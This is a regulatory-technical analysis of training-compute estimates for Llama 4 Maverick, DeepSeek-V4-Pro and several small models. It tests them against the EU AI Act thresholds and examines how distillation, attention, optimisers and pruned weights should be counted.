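Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model that Meta released in April 2025. Its own training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the European threshold of 10^25. But Maverick learned partly from the outputs of Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model. Running Behemoth once over all of Maverick's training data would take more than five times the compute used to train Maverick. Whether Maverick exceeds the threshold therefore depends mainly on which of Behemoth's operations count.

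The figures for Maverick come from Meta's model card, reproduced in NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct*, and those for Behemoth from Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025).

| Input | Maverick | Behemoth |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 400 billion | nearly 2 trillion |
| Active parameters | 17 billion | 288 billion |
| Training tokens | about 22 trillion | more than 30 trillion |
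| H100-hours | 2.38 million | not published |
| Speed per chip | not published | 390 trillion operations per second |

Behemoth's token count is the least certain of these. Meta gives 30 trillion tokens as the size of its overall training mixture but doesn't tie that figure to one model, and Behemoth was still in training at the time. The number is plausible, since a commenter in the forum thread *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* calculates that about 35 trillion tokens would be best for a model of Behemoth's shape. Meta apparently never released Behemoth. Its *Llama 4* page offers Maverick and a smaller model, Scout, for download, and Lockwood writes in the research notes *Llama 4* that Meta abandoned Behemoth because it performed poorly.

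### How Maverick learned from Behemoth

In ordinary pre-training, a model is trained to predict the token that comes next in a text, such as "sofa" in "The cat slept on the sofa". In distillation, a "teacher" model processes the same text, and its probabilities for the next token become a target for a smaller "student" model. The teacher might give "sofa" 30%, "bed" 25% and "roof" 5%, so the student also learns which other words would have made sense.

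Developers can combine the two targets. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the student's error (leaving out a small stabilising term) as

(1 − λ) × error against the actual token + λ × error against the teacher's probabilities,

where λ is between 0 and 1. They set λ to 1 in their main experiments, so those students learned only from the teacher. Meta varied the weighting while Maverick trained.

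The teacher needs only a single forward pass to compute its probabilities at every position in an existing text. It doesn't need a backward pass because its parameters don't have to change. For Behemoth, the forward pass takes 2 × 288 billion = 576 billion FLOP per token, while training Maverick on the same token takes only 6 × 17 billion = 102 billion FLOP.

Meta avoided much of this cost through what it calls codistillation. Behemoth had to calculate next-token probabilities during its own training anyway, because the software uses them to measure its error. Maverick could learn from the same probabilities without a second pass. According to Meta, this covered the majority of the data used to train the student, and Meta ran separate Behemoth passes for data that it added later. (Codistillation can also mean that two models teach each other, but Meta describes only Behemoth teaching Maverick.)

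### Three possible totals

Maverick's own run comes to

6 × (17 × 10^9) × (22 × 10^12) = 2.24 × 10^24 FLOP.

This estimate uses active parameters. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, specified the parameters "active in each forward pass" in a footnote to its draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025). The matching passage in the final guidelines has no such footnote, but their general formula leads to the same result. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta has not published its own total, according to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*.

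A Behemoth forward pass for every one of Maverick's tokens would add

2 × (288 × 10^9) × (22 × 10^12) = 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is above the threshold even without Maverick's own training. Behemoth's training, on 30 trillion tokens, took about

6 × (288 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 5.18 × 10^25 FLOP.

| What counts | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Maverick's own run | 2.24 × 10^24 |
| Maverick's run and a Behemoth pass for every token | 1.49 × 10^25 |
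| Maverick's run and all of Behemoth's training | 5.41 × 10^25 |

The totals leave out attention and any training after pre-training, for which Meta gives no figures. All are below California's threshold of 10^26. Even if Meta had run every teacher pass separately, on top of Behemoth's training, the sum would be 6.7 × 10^25.

### Which of Behemoth's operations count

The compute used to train Behemoth itself doesn't count towards Maverick's total, because the European Commission expressly exempts the training of parent models in distillation. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm summary from Technology's Legal Edge, instead treats distilled and quantised versions alike and counts the original model's compute for both when deciding whether they are general-purpose. That is right for a quantised model, which keeps the original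 parameters and stores them with fewer bits, but a distilled model like Maverick has its own parameters, and the exemption applies to it.

Under the exemption, Behemoth's 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP may, oddly, not count towards any model on the market. The provider of a parent model has to answer for its training compute if the parent is on the market, but Behemoth apparently never reached it. Busbridge and colleagues also give a reason to think that a teacher's training may be relevant to the compute behind its student. They found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only when the teacher already exists or has other uses. A developer who must train a teacher for a single student would do better to spend the compute on training the student in the ordinary way.

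Whether to count the separate passes is less clear, because the guidelines exempt *training* a parent model but don't mention running it. The best argument for counting them is that they serve the same purpose as generating synthetic data, and the Commission counts the forward passes used to generate unpublished synthetic data. If Behemoth had written 1 trillion tokens of private training text for Maverick, Meta would have to count 2 × 288 billion FLOP for each token. Calculating probabilities for 1 trillion tokens of existing text takes the same number of operations, and it would be strange to exclude them just because Behemoth was scoring text instead of writing it. The Commission's general rule also covers all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and Meta credits codistillation with substantial improvements in quality.

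A provider could respond that "synthetic data" means generated text or images, that Maverick's text was mostly not synthetic, and that Behemoth only supplied labels for it. The provider could add that the exemption for parent models would achieve little if the same companies still had to count a large teacher's forward passes, so the Commission must have meant to exempt the teacher's whole contribution. This seems weaker to me than the argument for counting, because the guidelines use the word "train" and the exemption still removes 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP in this case.

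The most natural reading is that Meta must count the separate passes but may leave out the shared ones. The shared passes fall clearly within the exemption. They were part of Behemoth's training, and the chips performed no extra operations for Maverick. A strict reader could still say that the shared passes should count under the general rule because they also contributed to Maverick's capabilities.

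Erben and colleagues would count at least some teacher passes in distillation, because they regard a teacher's probabilities as training signals that are specific to the student and hard to reuse. If the teacher is frozen, meaning its parameters no longer change, they would count its forward passes but not its training.

The study's reasoning doesn't fit Maverick very well. Behemoth's probabilities for a given text depend on the text and on Behemoth, not on Maverick's progress in training, so Meta could save them and use them for another student. The study's own test is whether a computation depends on the current state of the model being trained, and by that test the work of computing these probabilities would not count. Behemoth also wasn't frozen. The study's annex lists the treatment of distillation as an open problem, so the study is fairly weak support for either reading.

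The Commission is also stricter about reuse. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic text because other developers could train on the text too, whereas the Commission counts that compute unless the text is public. If the compute behind a private dataset counts even though the data could be reused, the compute behind a teacher model's private output probabilities probably should too.

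Two companies could train identical students and report very different totals. A company that saves the teacher's probabilities during the teacher's training would report 2.24 × 10^24 FLOP for a model like Maverick. A company that runs the finished teacher over the same data afterwards would report 1.49 × 10^25, or 6.6 times as much. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also went through a distillation stage, and its total is much closer to the threshold, so a smaller difference could push it over.

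### How many separate passes would cross the threshold

If *s* is the share of Maverick's tokens for which Meta ran a separate Behemoth pass, the total is

2.24 × 10^24 + *s* × 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP.

It reaches 10^25 when *s* is about 61%.

| Share of tokens with a separate pass | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.24 × 10^24 |
| 10% | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| 25% | 5.4 × 10^24 |
| 50% | 8.6 × 10^24 |
| 61% | 1.0 × 10^25 |
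| 100% | 1.49 × 10^25 |

Meta said that sharing covered the majority of the data. If "majority" refers to tokens, *s* is below 50% and Maverick's total is between 2.24 and 8.6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Most of that range comes from outsiders not knowing how many separate passes Meta ran. Meta should know the number, and can choose only whether to count those passes.

Once *s* passes about 38%, the total exceeds 7 × 10^24, and the error margin means that an acceptable report could be above the threshold. The short formula also gives a total that is a little low. For DeepSeek-V3, a fuller count was 20% higher, mainly because of attention. If the fuller counts for Maverick and Behemoth were both 17% higher, separate passes on half the tokens would be enough to reach 10^25. "The majority" is therefore much less reassuring if it means 51% than if it means 90%.

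Scout, the smaller model, could fall closer to the threshold. It also has 17 billion active parameters but trained on about 40 trillion tokens, which takes 4.08 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta credits distillation from Behemoth for both models, although it describes codistillation only for Maverick. If Scout learned from Behemoth throughout pre-training, and Behemoth's own training covered 30 trillion of Scout's 40 trillion tokens, separate Behemoth passes over the other 10 trillion would add 5.76 × 10^24 FLOP. The total would be 9.84 × 10^24, just under the threshold. This scenario is speculative, because Scout may have had no teacher during pre-training, or the extra tokens may have been repeats for which Meta could reuse saved probabilities.

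### From the GPU-hours

Maverick's 2.38 million H100-hours could have produced at most

2.38 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 = 8.47 × 10^24 operations

at the 16-bit peak, or twice as many at the 8-bit peak. Meta trained Behemoth with 8-bit numbers but doesn't make clear whether it did the same for Maverick.

| Peak used | Utilisation | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 26%, implied by Maverick's own run | 2.24 × 10^24 |
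| 16-bit | 39%, from Behemoth's speed | 3.34 × 10^24 |
| 16-bit | 50%, assumed | 4.24 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit | 50%, assumed | 8.48 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit | 100%, no utilisation factor | 1.70 × 10^25 |

Only the last row is above the threshold, and it is a ceiling, not a realistic estimate. The estimate from Behemoth's speed is probably the best an outsider could do without the token count. It would be an acceptable report for Maverick's own run if the true amount were at least 2.34 × 10^24, which is 4% more than the short formula gives.

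These hours can't include a Behemoth pass for every token. Completing 1.49 × 10^25 FLOP in 2.38 million hours would require an average of 1,740 trillion operations per second per chip, which is 88% of the 8-bit peak and about four and a half times the speed Meta reported for Behemoth. At Behemoth's speed, the hours would allow separate passes on only about 9% of the tokens.

A comparison with Scout suggests that Maverick's listed hours include even fewer hours of Behemoth's work. The card lists 5.0 million hours for Scout's 40 trillion tokens, or 125,000 per trillion. At that rate, Maverick's 22 trillion tokens would take 2.75 million hours, which is more than the card lists, even with none of Behemoth's work included. But Scout may have been slower to train, since Meta used very long texts for it, and its hours could include some teacher passes.

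Either Meta ran few separate passes, or it ran them on machines whose hours are not on the card. The second explanation is quite possible, because the card has no row for Behemoth. Hardware-based estimates normally include work that a formula misses, but only if someone has logged the machines that did it. If Meta ran separate passes for nearly half of Maverick's tokens, a regulator with only Maverick's logs could miss about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and would need Behemoth's logs to count it.

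## DeepSeek-V4-Pro: about 3% below the European threshold

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts language model that DeepSeek released as a preview in April 2026 and replaced with an official version in August. By the short formula, its pre-training took 3% less compute than the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The formula leaves out several kinds of computation that are each larger than that gap, so details of the count that made no legal difference for DeepSeek-V3 could decide this model's legal status.

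The inputs come from DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Input | Published value |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.6 trillion in total, 49 billion active |
| Pre-training tokens | 33 trillion |
| Layers | 61, with a width of 7,168 |
| Experts per layer | 384, of which each token uses 6, plus one that every token uses |
| Vocabulary | about 128,000 tokens |
| Sequence length | 4,000 tokens at first, then 16,000, 64,000 and 1 million |

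The short formula gives

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) = 9.70 × 10^24 FLOP,

so an addition of 3.1%, or about 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP, reaches the threshold. Rounding in the published inputs can't close the gap. Even 49.5 billion parameters and 33.5 trillion tokens would give only 9.95 × 10^24. (The smaller model in the family, V4-Flash, has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.5 × 10^24.)

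### What the 49 billion parameters include

A careful count leaves out the token embedding table, which has about 129,000 × 7,168 ≈ 0.93 billion parameters. If DeepSeek's 49 billion includes the table, removing it lowers the compute estimate by 1.9%, to 9.52 × 10^24 FLOP. The output layer is the same size, but it belongs in the count because the model multiplies by all of it for every token.

The V4 report doesn't define "active" parameters. The weight documentation that DeepSeek (2024) published with V3 does, but its two versions differ. One gives V3 36.7 billion active parameters, including the embedding table and the output layer, while the other gives 36.6 billion, including the output layer but not the embedding table. These figures can't both be correct, because leaving out the embedding table's 0.93 billion parameters should lower the count by more than 0.1 billion.

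V3's published dimensions show that the version of DeepSeek's documentation that leaves out the embedding table is correct. V3 has 35.7 billion active parameters without the embedding table and output layer, 36.6 billion with the output layer, and 37.6 billion with both.

The same exercise works for V4-Pro. Each expert consists of three tables of 7,168 × 3,072 numbers, and each token uses seven experts in each of the 61 layers:

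61 × 7 × 3 × 7,168 × 3,072 ≈ 28.21 billion parameters.

Attention has about 19.46 billion parameters, the routers and the connections between layers have 0.25 billion, and the output layer has 0.93 billion. These bring the total to 48.85 billion, which rounds to DeepSeek's published 49 billion. Including the embedding table would raise it to 49.78 billion, which rounds to 50 billion. The published figure therefore almost certainly excludes the table, and a provider that subtracted the table from that figure would be subtracting it twice.

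With 48.85 billion parameters, the formula gives 9.67 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Work that the formula leaves out

**The prediction module.** Like V3, V4-Pro has an extra module that learns to predict the token after the next one. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, which lists the model's configuration, this module compares each token only with recent ones. If its design otherwise follows V3's, it uses about 1.8 billion parameters per token, half of them in a second pass through the output layer. That adds

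6 × (1.8 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP,

or 3.7%, and brings the total to 1.003 × 10^25. The module alone takes the model over the threshold, though only just. If it were the size that DeepSeek's documentation gives for V3's module, 1.5 billion active parameters, the total would be 9.97 × 10^24.

This module's operations should be counted, even though the model can generate text without the module. They contribute directly to parameter updates, because the module's errors also adjust the main model's parameters during training.

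**Attention.** DeepSeek reduced the cost of attention by merging earlier tokens into compressed entries. In 30 of the layers, each entry stands for 4 tokens, and in the other 31 it stands for 128. Every layer also looks at the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. Each layer has 128 attention heads, and for every entry each head multiplies 512 pairs of numbers to make the comparison and another 512 to combine the information. With the backward pass, that is

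6 × 128 × (512 + 512) ≈ 7.9 × 10^5 FLOP per entry.

In a sequence of 4,096 tokens, a token has 2,048 earlier ones on average. It therefore attends to 512 + 128 entries in the first kind of layer and 16 + 128 in the second, or about 23,700 across the model. This takes 1.9 × 10^10 FLOP per token, which is 6.3% of the short formula's figure. Over 33 trillion tokens, it adds 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the shortfall from the threshold.

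The true figure for the early part of the run is lower, because DeepSeek packed several documents into each sequence and blocked attention between them. If the documents were so short that only the uncompressed tokens mattered, attention would add 2.1%. Attention alone would bring the total up to the threshold if the average token came from a document of at least roughly 1,100 tokens, or some 800 words. Much ordinary text is longer than that, but DeepSeek hasn't published the lengths of its documents.

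Longer sequences push the other way. The next table assumes that a single document fills each sequence.

| Sequence length | Attention, as a share of the short formula |
|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 6% |
| 16,000 tokens | 19% |
| 64,000 tokens | 16% |
| 1 million tokens | 110% |

The share falls slightly at 64,000 tokens because DeepSeek switched on a selection step at that length. In the layers with 4-token entries, each token then attends to at most 1,024 entries. A small component scores all the entries to select these, and at a million tokens the scoring takes more compute than the attention itself. DeepSeek doesn't disclose how many training tokens it used at each length. If 1% of the tokens were in million-token sequences, they would add about 1.1% to the total compute.

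**The optimiser.** The optimiser is the software that adjusts the parameters after each training step. The usual kind does a handful of operations per parameter, too few to matter. For most of V4-Pro, DeepSeek used a newer one called Muon, which puts each table of parameter adjustments through ten rounds of matrix multiplication first. For one expert table that takes

10 × (4 × 3,072² × 7,168 + 2 × 3,072³) ≈ 3.3 × 10^12 FLOP.

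The model has 61 × 385 × 3 ≈ 70,500 such tables, and training updates all of them at every step, including those of experts that a given token doesn't use. At up to 94.4 million tokens per step, 33 trillion tokens take about 350,000 steps. Multiplying the compute per table update by the number of tables and steps gives 8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.8%. This is one of the few ways a mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count affects its training compute.

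**Extra routing passes.** The model's error sometimes spiked during training. DeepSeek found that it could reduce these spikes by having the routers use slightly older parameters to choose experts. This required an additional forward pass over the data some steps in advance, with the choices stored for later. A forward pass is a third of the normal work, so these extra passes alone would close the gap to the threshold if they had been run on about 9% of the tokens.

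The mode probably didn't add enough operations to bring the model up to the threshold. The software used it only for a while after each spike, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports that it added about 20% to the training time while it was active and a "negligible" amount overall. If negligible means less than 1% of the total time, the mode was active for at most 5% of the run and added at most 1.7% to the operations. The exemption for recomputed activations doesn't fit the mode's extra passes, because they used different parameters and changed which experts the model trained.

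After each spike, the software also went back to an earlier saved copy of the model. As with any abandoned training, it is unclear whether the discarded steps count toward the compute total.

### Small corrections against a smaller gap

| Choice | Change to 9.70 × 10^24 | Reaches 10^25 alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the embedding table (probably a mistake here) | −1.9% | No |
| Adding the prediction module | +3.7% | Yes |
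| Adding attention, at a sequence length of 4,000 | +2.1% to +6.3% | Depends on document length |
| Adding Muon's multiplications | +0.8% | No |
| Adding the extra routing passes | probably under 1.7% | No |

The Frontier Model Forum accepts shortcuts that together change the total by less than 5%. Every item in the table except attention with long documents is below 5%, so a developer that left out only the prediction module would be following the Forum's advice. Yet whether the developer counts that module determines whether the model is above or below the threshold. A 5% tolerance is therefore too coarse for a model at 97% of the threshold, although it would be harmless for one at half.

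Adding the prediction module, attention and Muon to the short formula's 9.67 × 10^24 FLOP gives between 1.03 and 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, before any long sequences or routing passes. The short formula's result is 6% to 10% lower than that, so the omissions together exceed the tolerance. Based on the published design, pre-training alone probably took V4-Pro slightly over 10^25 FLOP.

The short formula's 9.70 × 10^24 is still an acceptable report under the Commission's margin, as long as the true amount is no more than 1.26 × 10^25. A report of 1.07 × 10^25 would also be acceptable. Unlike the two counts for Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-V3, these two counts fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and neither depends on guessing a utilisation.

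### Specialists, distillation and the final model

After pre-training, DeepSeek trained specialist models from the base model for subjects such as mathematics, coding and the use of software tools. Each went through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then combined more than ten of them into one model, the student, by what it calls on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, the relevant specialist calculates probabilities for every token in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.

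Unlike Llama 4 Maverick, which learned from existing text and a teacher 17 times as large, DeepSeek-V4-Pro learns from text it writes itself, and its specialist teachers are the same size as it is. For each token, writing takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, a specialist's scoring takes 2, and training the student takes 6. With 49 billion active parameters, the total is 10 × 49 × 10^9 = 4.9 × 10^11 FLOP per token. About 610 billion tokens of distillation would therefore bring the short formula's estimate up to the European threshold, or 760 billion if the scoring is not counted.

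Under the EU guidelines, the parts of this process fall into different groups:

| Work | Treatment for the 10^25 test |
|---|---|
| Training the final model by distillation | Counts |
| Writing the answers it trains on | Counts, under the general rule |
| Running the specialists to score those answers | Unsettled, as for any teacher model |
| Training the specialists | Unsettled; arguably exempt |

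DeepSeek has a good case for leaving out the training of the specialists, because parent models in distillation are exempt. The rule on merging models would count the compute behind every specialist, but it seems to concern models whose parameters a developer combines. DeepSeek presents distillation as a way to avoid the loss of quality that such merging often causes.

But the case for the exemption is weaker here than it was for Maverick. The specialists all come from V4-Pro's own pre-training run, so the Commission would probably regard them as versions of the same model rather than as its parents. They were also a planned step towards the final model. If the student started from one of the specialists' parameters, that specialist's training counts however the exemption is read.

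For tasks without a clear right answer, DeepSeek did not use a separate reward model. It had the model under training grade the answers, and also trained it to grade better. The exemption for reward models therefore doesn't apply, and the compute used for grading and for learning to grade should count or not count along with the rest of the specialist's training.

How much compute any of this took is unknown. *DeepSeek V4*, an online comparison of the company's models, reports that post-training for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, used more than 10% as much compute as pre-training. It describes V4's post-training as "comparable" in scale but gives no figure, so V3.2's share is only an illustration. If V4-Pro's post-training added 10% to the short formula's operation count, the total would be 1.07 × 10^25.

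Two things could make the countable part of post-training much smaller. First, its share of the operations may be lower than its share of the cost, because chips usually do less arithmetic per hour while they generate text. If they did a third as much, a 10% share of the hours would be a 3.3% share of the operations, and the total would be 1.002 × 10^25, just above the threshold. Second, if the specialists' training is exempt and took more than about 70% of a post-training budget of 10%, the rest would be too small to bring the total up to the threshold.

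Synthetic text in the pre-training data could also count. In the later part of the run, DeepSeek added "agentic data", which shows a model working through tasks with tools, but it does not say how much it added or where the data came from. If a model with V3.2's 37 billion active parameters wrote some of the training text and DeepSeek kept that text private, each token would add 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP. Closing the gap to the threshold would take about 4 trillion such tokens, an eighth of the training data.

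### The August version

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 on 13 August 2026 to regain ground on Chinese rivals, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026). Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, which reproduces DeepSeek's model card, describes the model as having the same structure as the preview, with an added module. The module speeds up text generation by drafting several tokens ahead for the main model to check together.

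The new version is much better at some tasks. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) reports that the score rose from 12.8 to 62.7 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, and from 72.1 to 87.9 on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. The drafting module can't explain these gains, since its purpose is speed. DeepSeek must have trained the model further, but neither card gives the amount.

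If the August version continues from the April one, the Commission's approach adds its further training to the same cumulative total. Starting from the short formula's figure, V4-Pro would reach the threshold after another 1.0 trillion tokens of ordinary training. Reinforcement learning would reach it with fewer tokens, because generating the model's answers also takes compute. Adding the 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP estimated for DeepSeek-R1's additional training would bring V4-Pro to 9.90 × 10^24 FLOP.

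The August update may or may not have closed the gap, but a second or third update could. Under this approach, a model's compute total never goes down, so a provider that keeps improving a model at 97% of the threshold should expect to cross it eventually, even if no single update is large. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the provider's notification to the Commission would then have to include the estimated compute and the method used to estimate it.

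The update might not add to the total, for either of two reasons. First, "structure" could mean only that the two versions share a design. DeepSeek might then have pre-trained the new version from scratch, and its compute would be counted separately, but that seems unlikely after less than four months. Second, DeepSeek had already deployed the preview in April, and the AI Act's phrase "prior to deployment" might exclude later training.

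Benchmark scores are a poor measure of how much compute an update used. NVIDIA's card also lists a July version of the smaller model, V4-Flash, which beats the April preview of V4-Pro on all ten benchmarks even though Flash took about a quarter as much compute to pre-train.

### No hours to check against

For V3, the GPU-hours showed that the count from the design was about right. The same check is not possible for V4-Pro, because the technical documentation that DeepSeek (2026) published in April covers the architecture, licence, permitted uses and types of training data, but not training compute, hardware or duration.

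Developers start training from random numbers, and those numbers depend partly on the chip that generates them. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, describes a search for traces of these starting values in the released parameters. The traces in V4-Pro match NVIDIA's GB200 or GB300, which are Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H800. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their chips.

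This is fairly strong evidence about which chips created the starting values, but weaker evidence about which chips did the training, because DeepSeek could have used different machines for the two steps, a limitation noted in the analysis.

Unemployment Labs also estimates that training took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months. Converting those figures into a hardware-based estimate would only reproduce the short formula's answer, because the analysis derived the number of chips from 6 × active parameters × tokens and an assumed utilisation of 35%. The stated range of 750 to 6,000 chips is also far too wide to test a gap of 3%.

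Actual GPU-hours would help only DeepSeek, because outsiders would still have to assume the utilisation. An outsider who assumed 35% and got 9.70 × 10^24 would get an estimate above the threshold by assuming just over 36%. Using the chips' 4-bit peak speed would add a larger error. DeepSeek prepared the experts for 4-bit storage during post-training, but the training software converted those numbers back to 8 bits before multiplying them, so the shorter format did not speed up training.

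### What the classification would change for DeepSeek

DeepSeek releases V4-Pro under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. According to the European Commission, the AI Act's exemption for open models covers three duties: keeping technical documentation for regulators, supplying documentation to companies that build on the model, and, for a provider outside the EU such as DeepSeek, appointing a representative in the EU. Charging for access through DeepSeek's own service shouldn't affect the exemption, as long as the parameters remain free to download. As with Apertus, a total above the threshold could end the exemption and bring safety duties, so a few per cent more compute could change DeepSeek's obligations.

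DeepSeek has already commissioned at least one assessment similar to the work those safety duties require. In November 2026, the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which tested the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. DeepSeek paid for the assessment but did not review or control it. The published summary gives no compute figure and doesn't address the model's status under the AI Act. Although the title mentions "systemic risk", a company can commission such an assessment without accepting that the law requires one.

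The findings could matter more than the title. Concordia AI found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open models in all five areas it tested. If V4-Pro were above the threshold, DeepSeek could cite this result to argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission might answer that the assessment measured dangerous capabilities, while the legal test concerns capabilities in general. It could also point to the August version's score on Terminal Bench 2.1, which is within half a point of the best score in NVIDIA's comparison.

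## Small models near 10^23: recalculating the Commission's own examples

Far more models are near the 10^23 threshold than near 10^25. By July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might exceed it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission estimates the training compute of eight unnamed small models to illustrate the two counting methods and to justify the 10^23 threshold. It uses only one method for each model. Three of the models match published model cards closely enough to be recalculated by the other method, which puts all three on the other side of the threshold.

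| Annex model | Probable identity | Annex figure (FLOP) | Other method (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, language, 3.8 billion parameters | Phi-3-mini | 7.5 × 10^22, from the design | 1.5 × 10^23, from GPU-hours at 50% |
| B, images, 1 billion parameters | Stable Diffusion 2 | about 10^23, from GPU-hours at 50% | 5 × 10^21 to 1.1 × 10^22, from the design |
| H, language, 1 billion parameters | Llama 3.2 1B | 6.5 × 10^23, from GPU-hours at 50% | 6.6 × 10^22, from the design |

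The identities are inferences from matching numbers. The Commission has not confirmed them.

### What the 10^23 figure decides

If a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP can generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text, its provider has to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open models can be exempt from the first two. Microsoft releases Phi-3-mini under the MIT licence, so if the model crossed the threshold, Microsoft would have to do little more than adopt a copyright policy and publish a data summary.

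The AI Act sets the 10^25 figure, but 10^23 appears only in the Commission's guidelines. The Act defines a general-purpose model without a compute threshold, as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission chose training compute as an "indicative criterion" because it combines model size and amount of training data in one figure that providers can easily estimate. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the draft guidelines proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of its earlier examples, all below 10^23, were unrepresentative because universities and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

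The Commission allows exceptions on both sides of the threshold, and the Act's recital on the subject uses different criteria. Under that recital, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should be considered to display significant generality. Phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on trillions of tokens, so it seems to meet that description even at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Recitals guide interpretation and do not create duties by themselves, but a court might give this one more weight than a number in non-binding guidelines. An estimate below 10^23 is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that a model is not general-purpose.

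### Llama 3.2 1B: a tenfold difference

The annex describes Model H as a language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s with 80 GB of memory. Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, the model card for a small model released in September 2024, lists the same hours and chip. It also gives 1.23 billion parameters and "up to" 9 trillion training tokens. The two methods give

370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.50 = 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

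6 × (1.23 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^12) = 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

(The annex gives the first result as 6.5 × 10^23.) The implied utilisation is 5%, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B and 35% for Llama 3.1 405B.

Small corrections to the formula can't explain a factor of ten. The model uses the same table to look up tokens and to produce its output, so nearly all its parameters are used in arithmetic for every token and none need to be subtracted. Attention is a larger share of the work in small models because they are narrower. With a width of about 2,000, which is typical for this size, and sequences of 8,000 tokens, attention would add as much as a third, bringing the total to 8.9 × 10^22. That is below the threshold, but close enough that an acceptable report could be above it.

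The total of 370,000 chip-hours is strangely high for a model this small. Training on 9 trillion tokens in that time means processing about 6,800 tokens per second per chip. The 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, which is more than six times as large, ran slightly faster than that on similar chips.

A comparison with Llama 3.2 3B, which is on the same card, gives a clue. That model has 3.21 billion parameters and took 460,000 hours. If both models trained on 9 trillion tokens, the larger one needed 1.07 × 10^23 more operations and 90,000 more hours. Those extra operations ran at

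1.07 × 10^23 ÷ (90,000 × 3,600) ≈ 3.3 × 10^14 per second,

or 33% of peak, which is perfectly ordinary. At that speed, the 1B model's own training would take only 56,000 hours. The other 314,000 or so would be time that both models needed regardless of size. Any two points fit a straight line, so the ordinary speed may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the hours contain a large block of something other than running the small model.

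Meta made the model by pruning, which means cutting parts out of a larger trained model, and then trained it further to recover the lost quality. The block of hours may include work on the larger model during pruning. If the chips ran at 33% of peak, that work came to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and any of it that trained parameters kept in the small model should count. Data loading may also have been slow, because the software had to read a teacher model's saved probabilities along with the text. That would add hours but almost no operations. Meta should be able to tell which explanation is correct.

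The teacher's forward passes are probably not in the 370,000 hours, because Meta lists 86,000 hours for them separately, shared between the 1B and 3B models. (At 40% of peak they come to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so counting even half of them would take the 1B model over the threshold.)

### Counting the inherited weights

Pruning matters for another reason: the annex counts the compute that trained any inherited weights. Meta's card doesn't name the model it pruned. Novita AI, a cloud company, identifies it as Llama 3.1 8B, which is plausible because that was the smallest model in the previous family. With 15 trillion tokens, its training took

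6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP,

and the total for Llama 3.2 1B becomes 7.9 × 10^23. The Commission's 6.5 × 10^23 is an acceptable estimate of that total. It is almost certainly right by accident, since the annex multiplies hours by an assumed utilisation and does not mention pruning.

It is unclear whether the rule applies here. The Commission wrote it for cumulative compute, and the narrower definition for models without systemic risk covers only compute that directly updates the parameters. Meta could argue that the earlier updates don't count because they were made to a different model. But those updates largely determined the values of the surviving parameters. The guidelines also treat every version derived from one large pre-training run as the same model, so Llama 3.2 1B might only be a later stage of Llama 3.1 8B, whose training compute is well above 10^23. Meta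 could answer that training on up to 9 trillion tokens is a large pre-training run in its own right.

I find the case for counting the inherited weights stronger, because otherwise a company could train a large model, cut it down and report only the last stage. A provider might propose counting the original compute only in proportion to the parameters that survived. The guidelines don't provide for this, and it wouldn't help Meta much, because 1.23 billion of 8 billion parameters is 15%, and 15% of 7.2 × 10^23 is 1.1 × 10^23, which is above the threshold before any further training.

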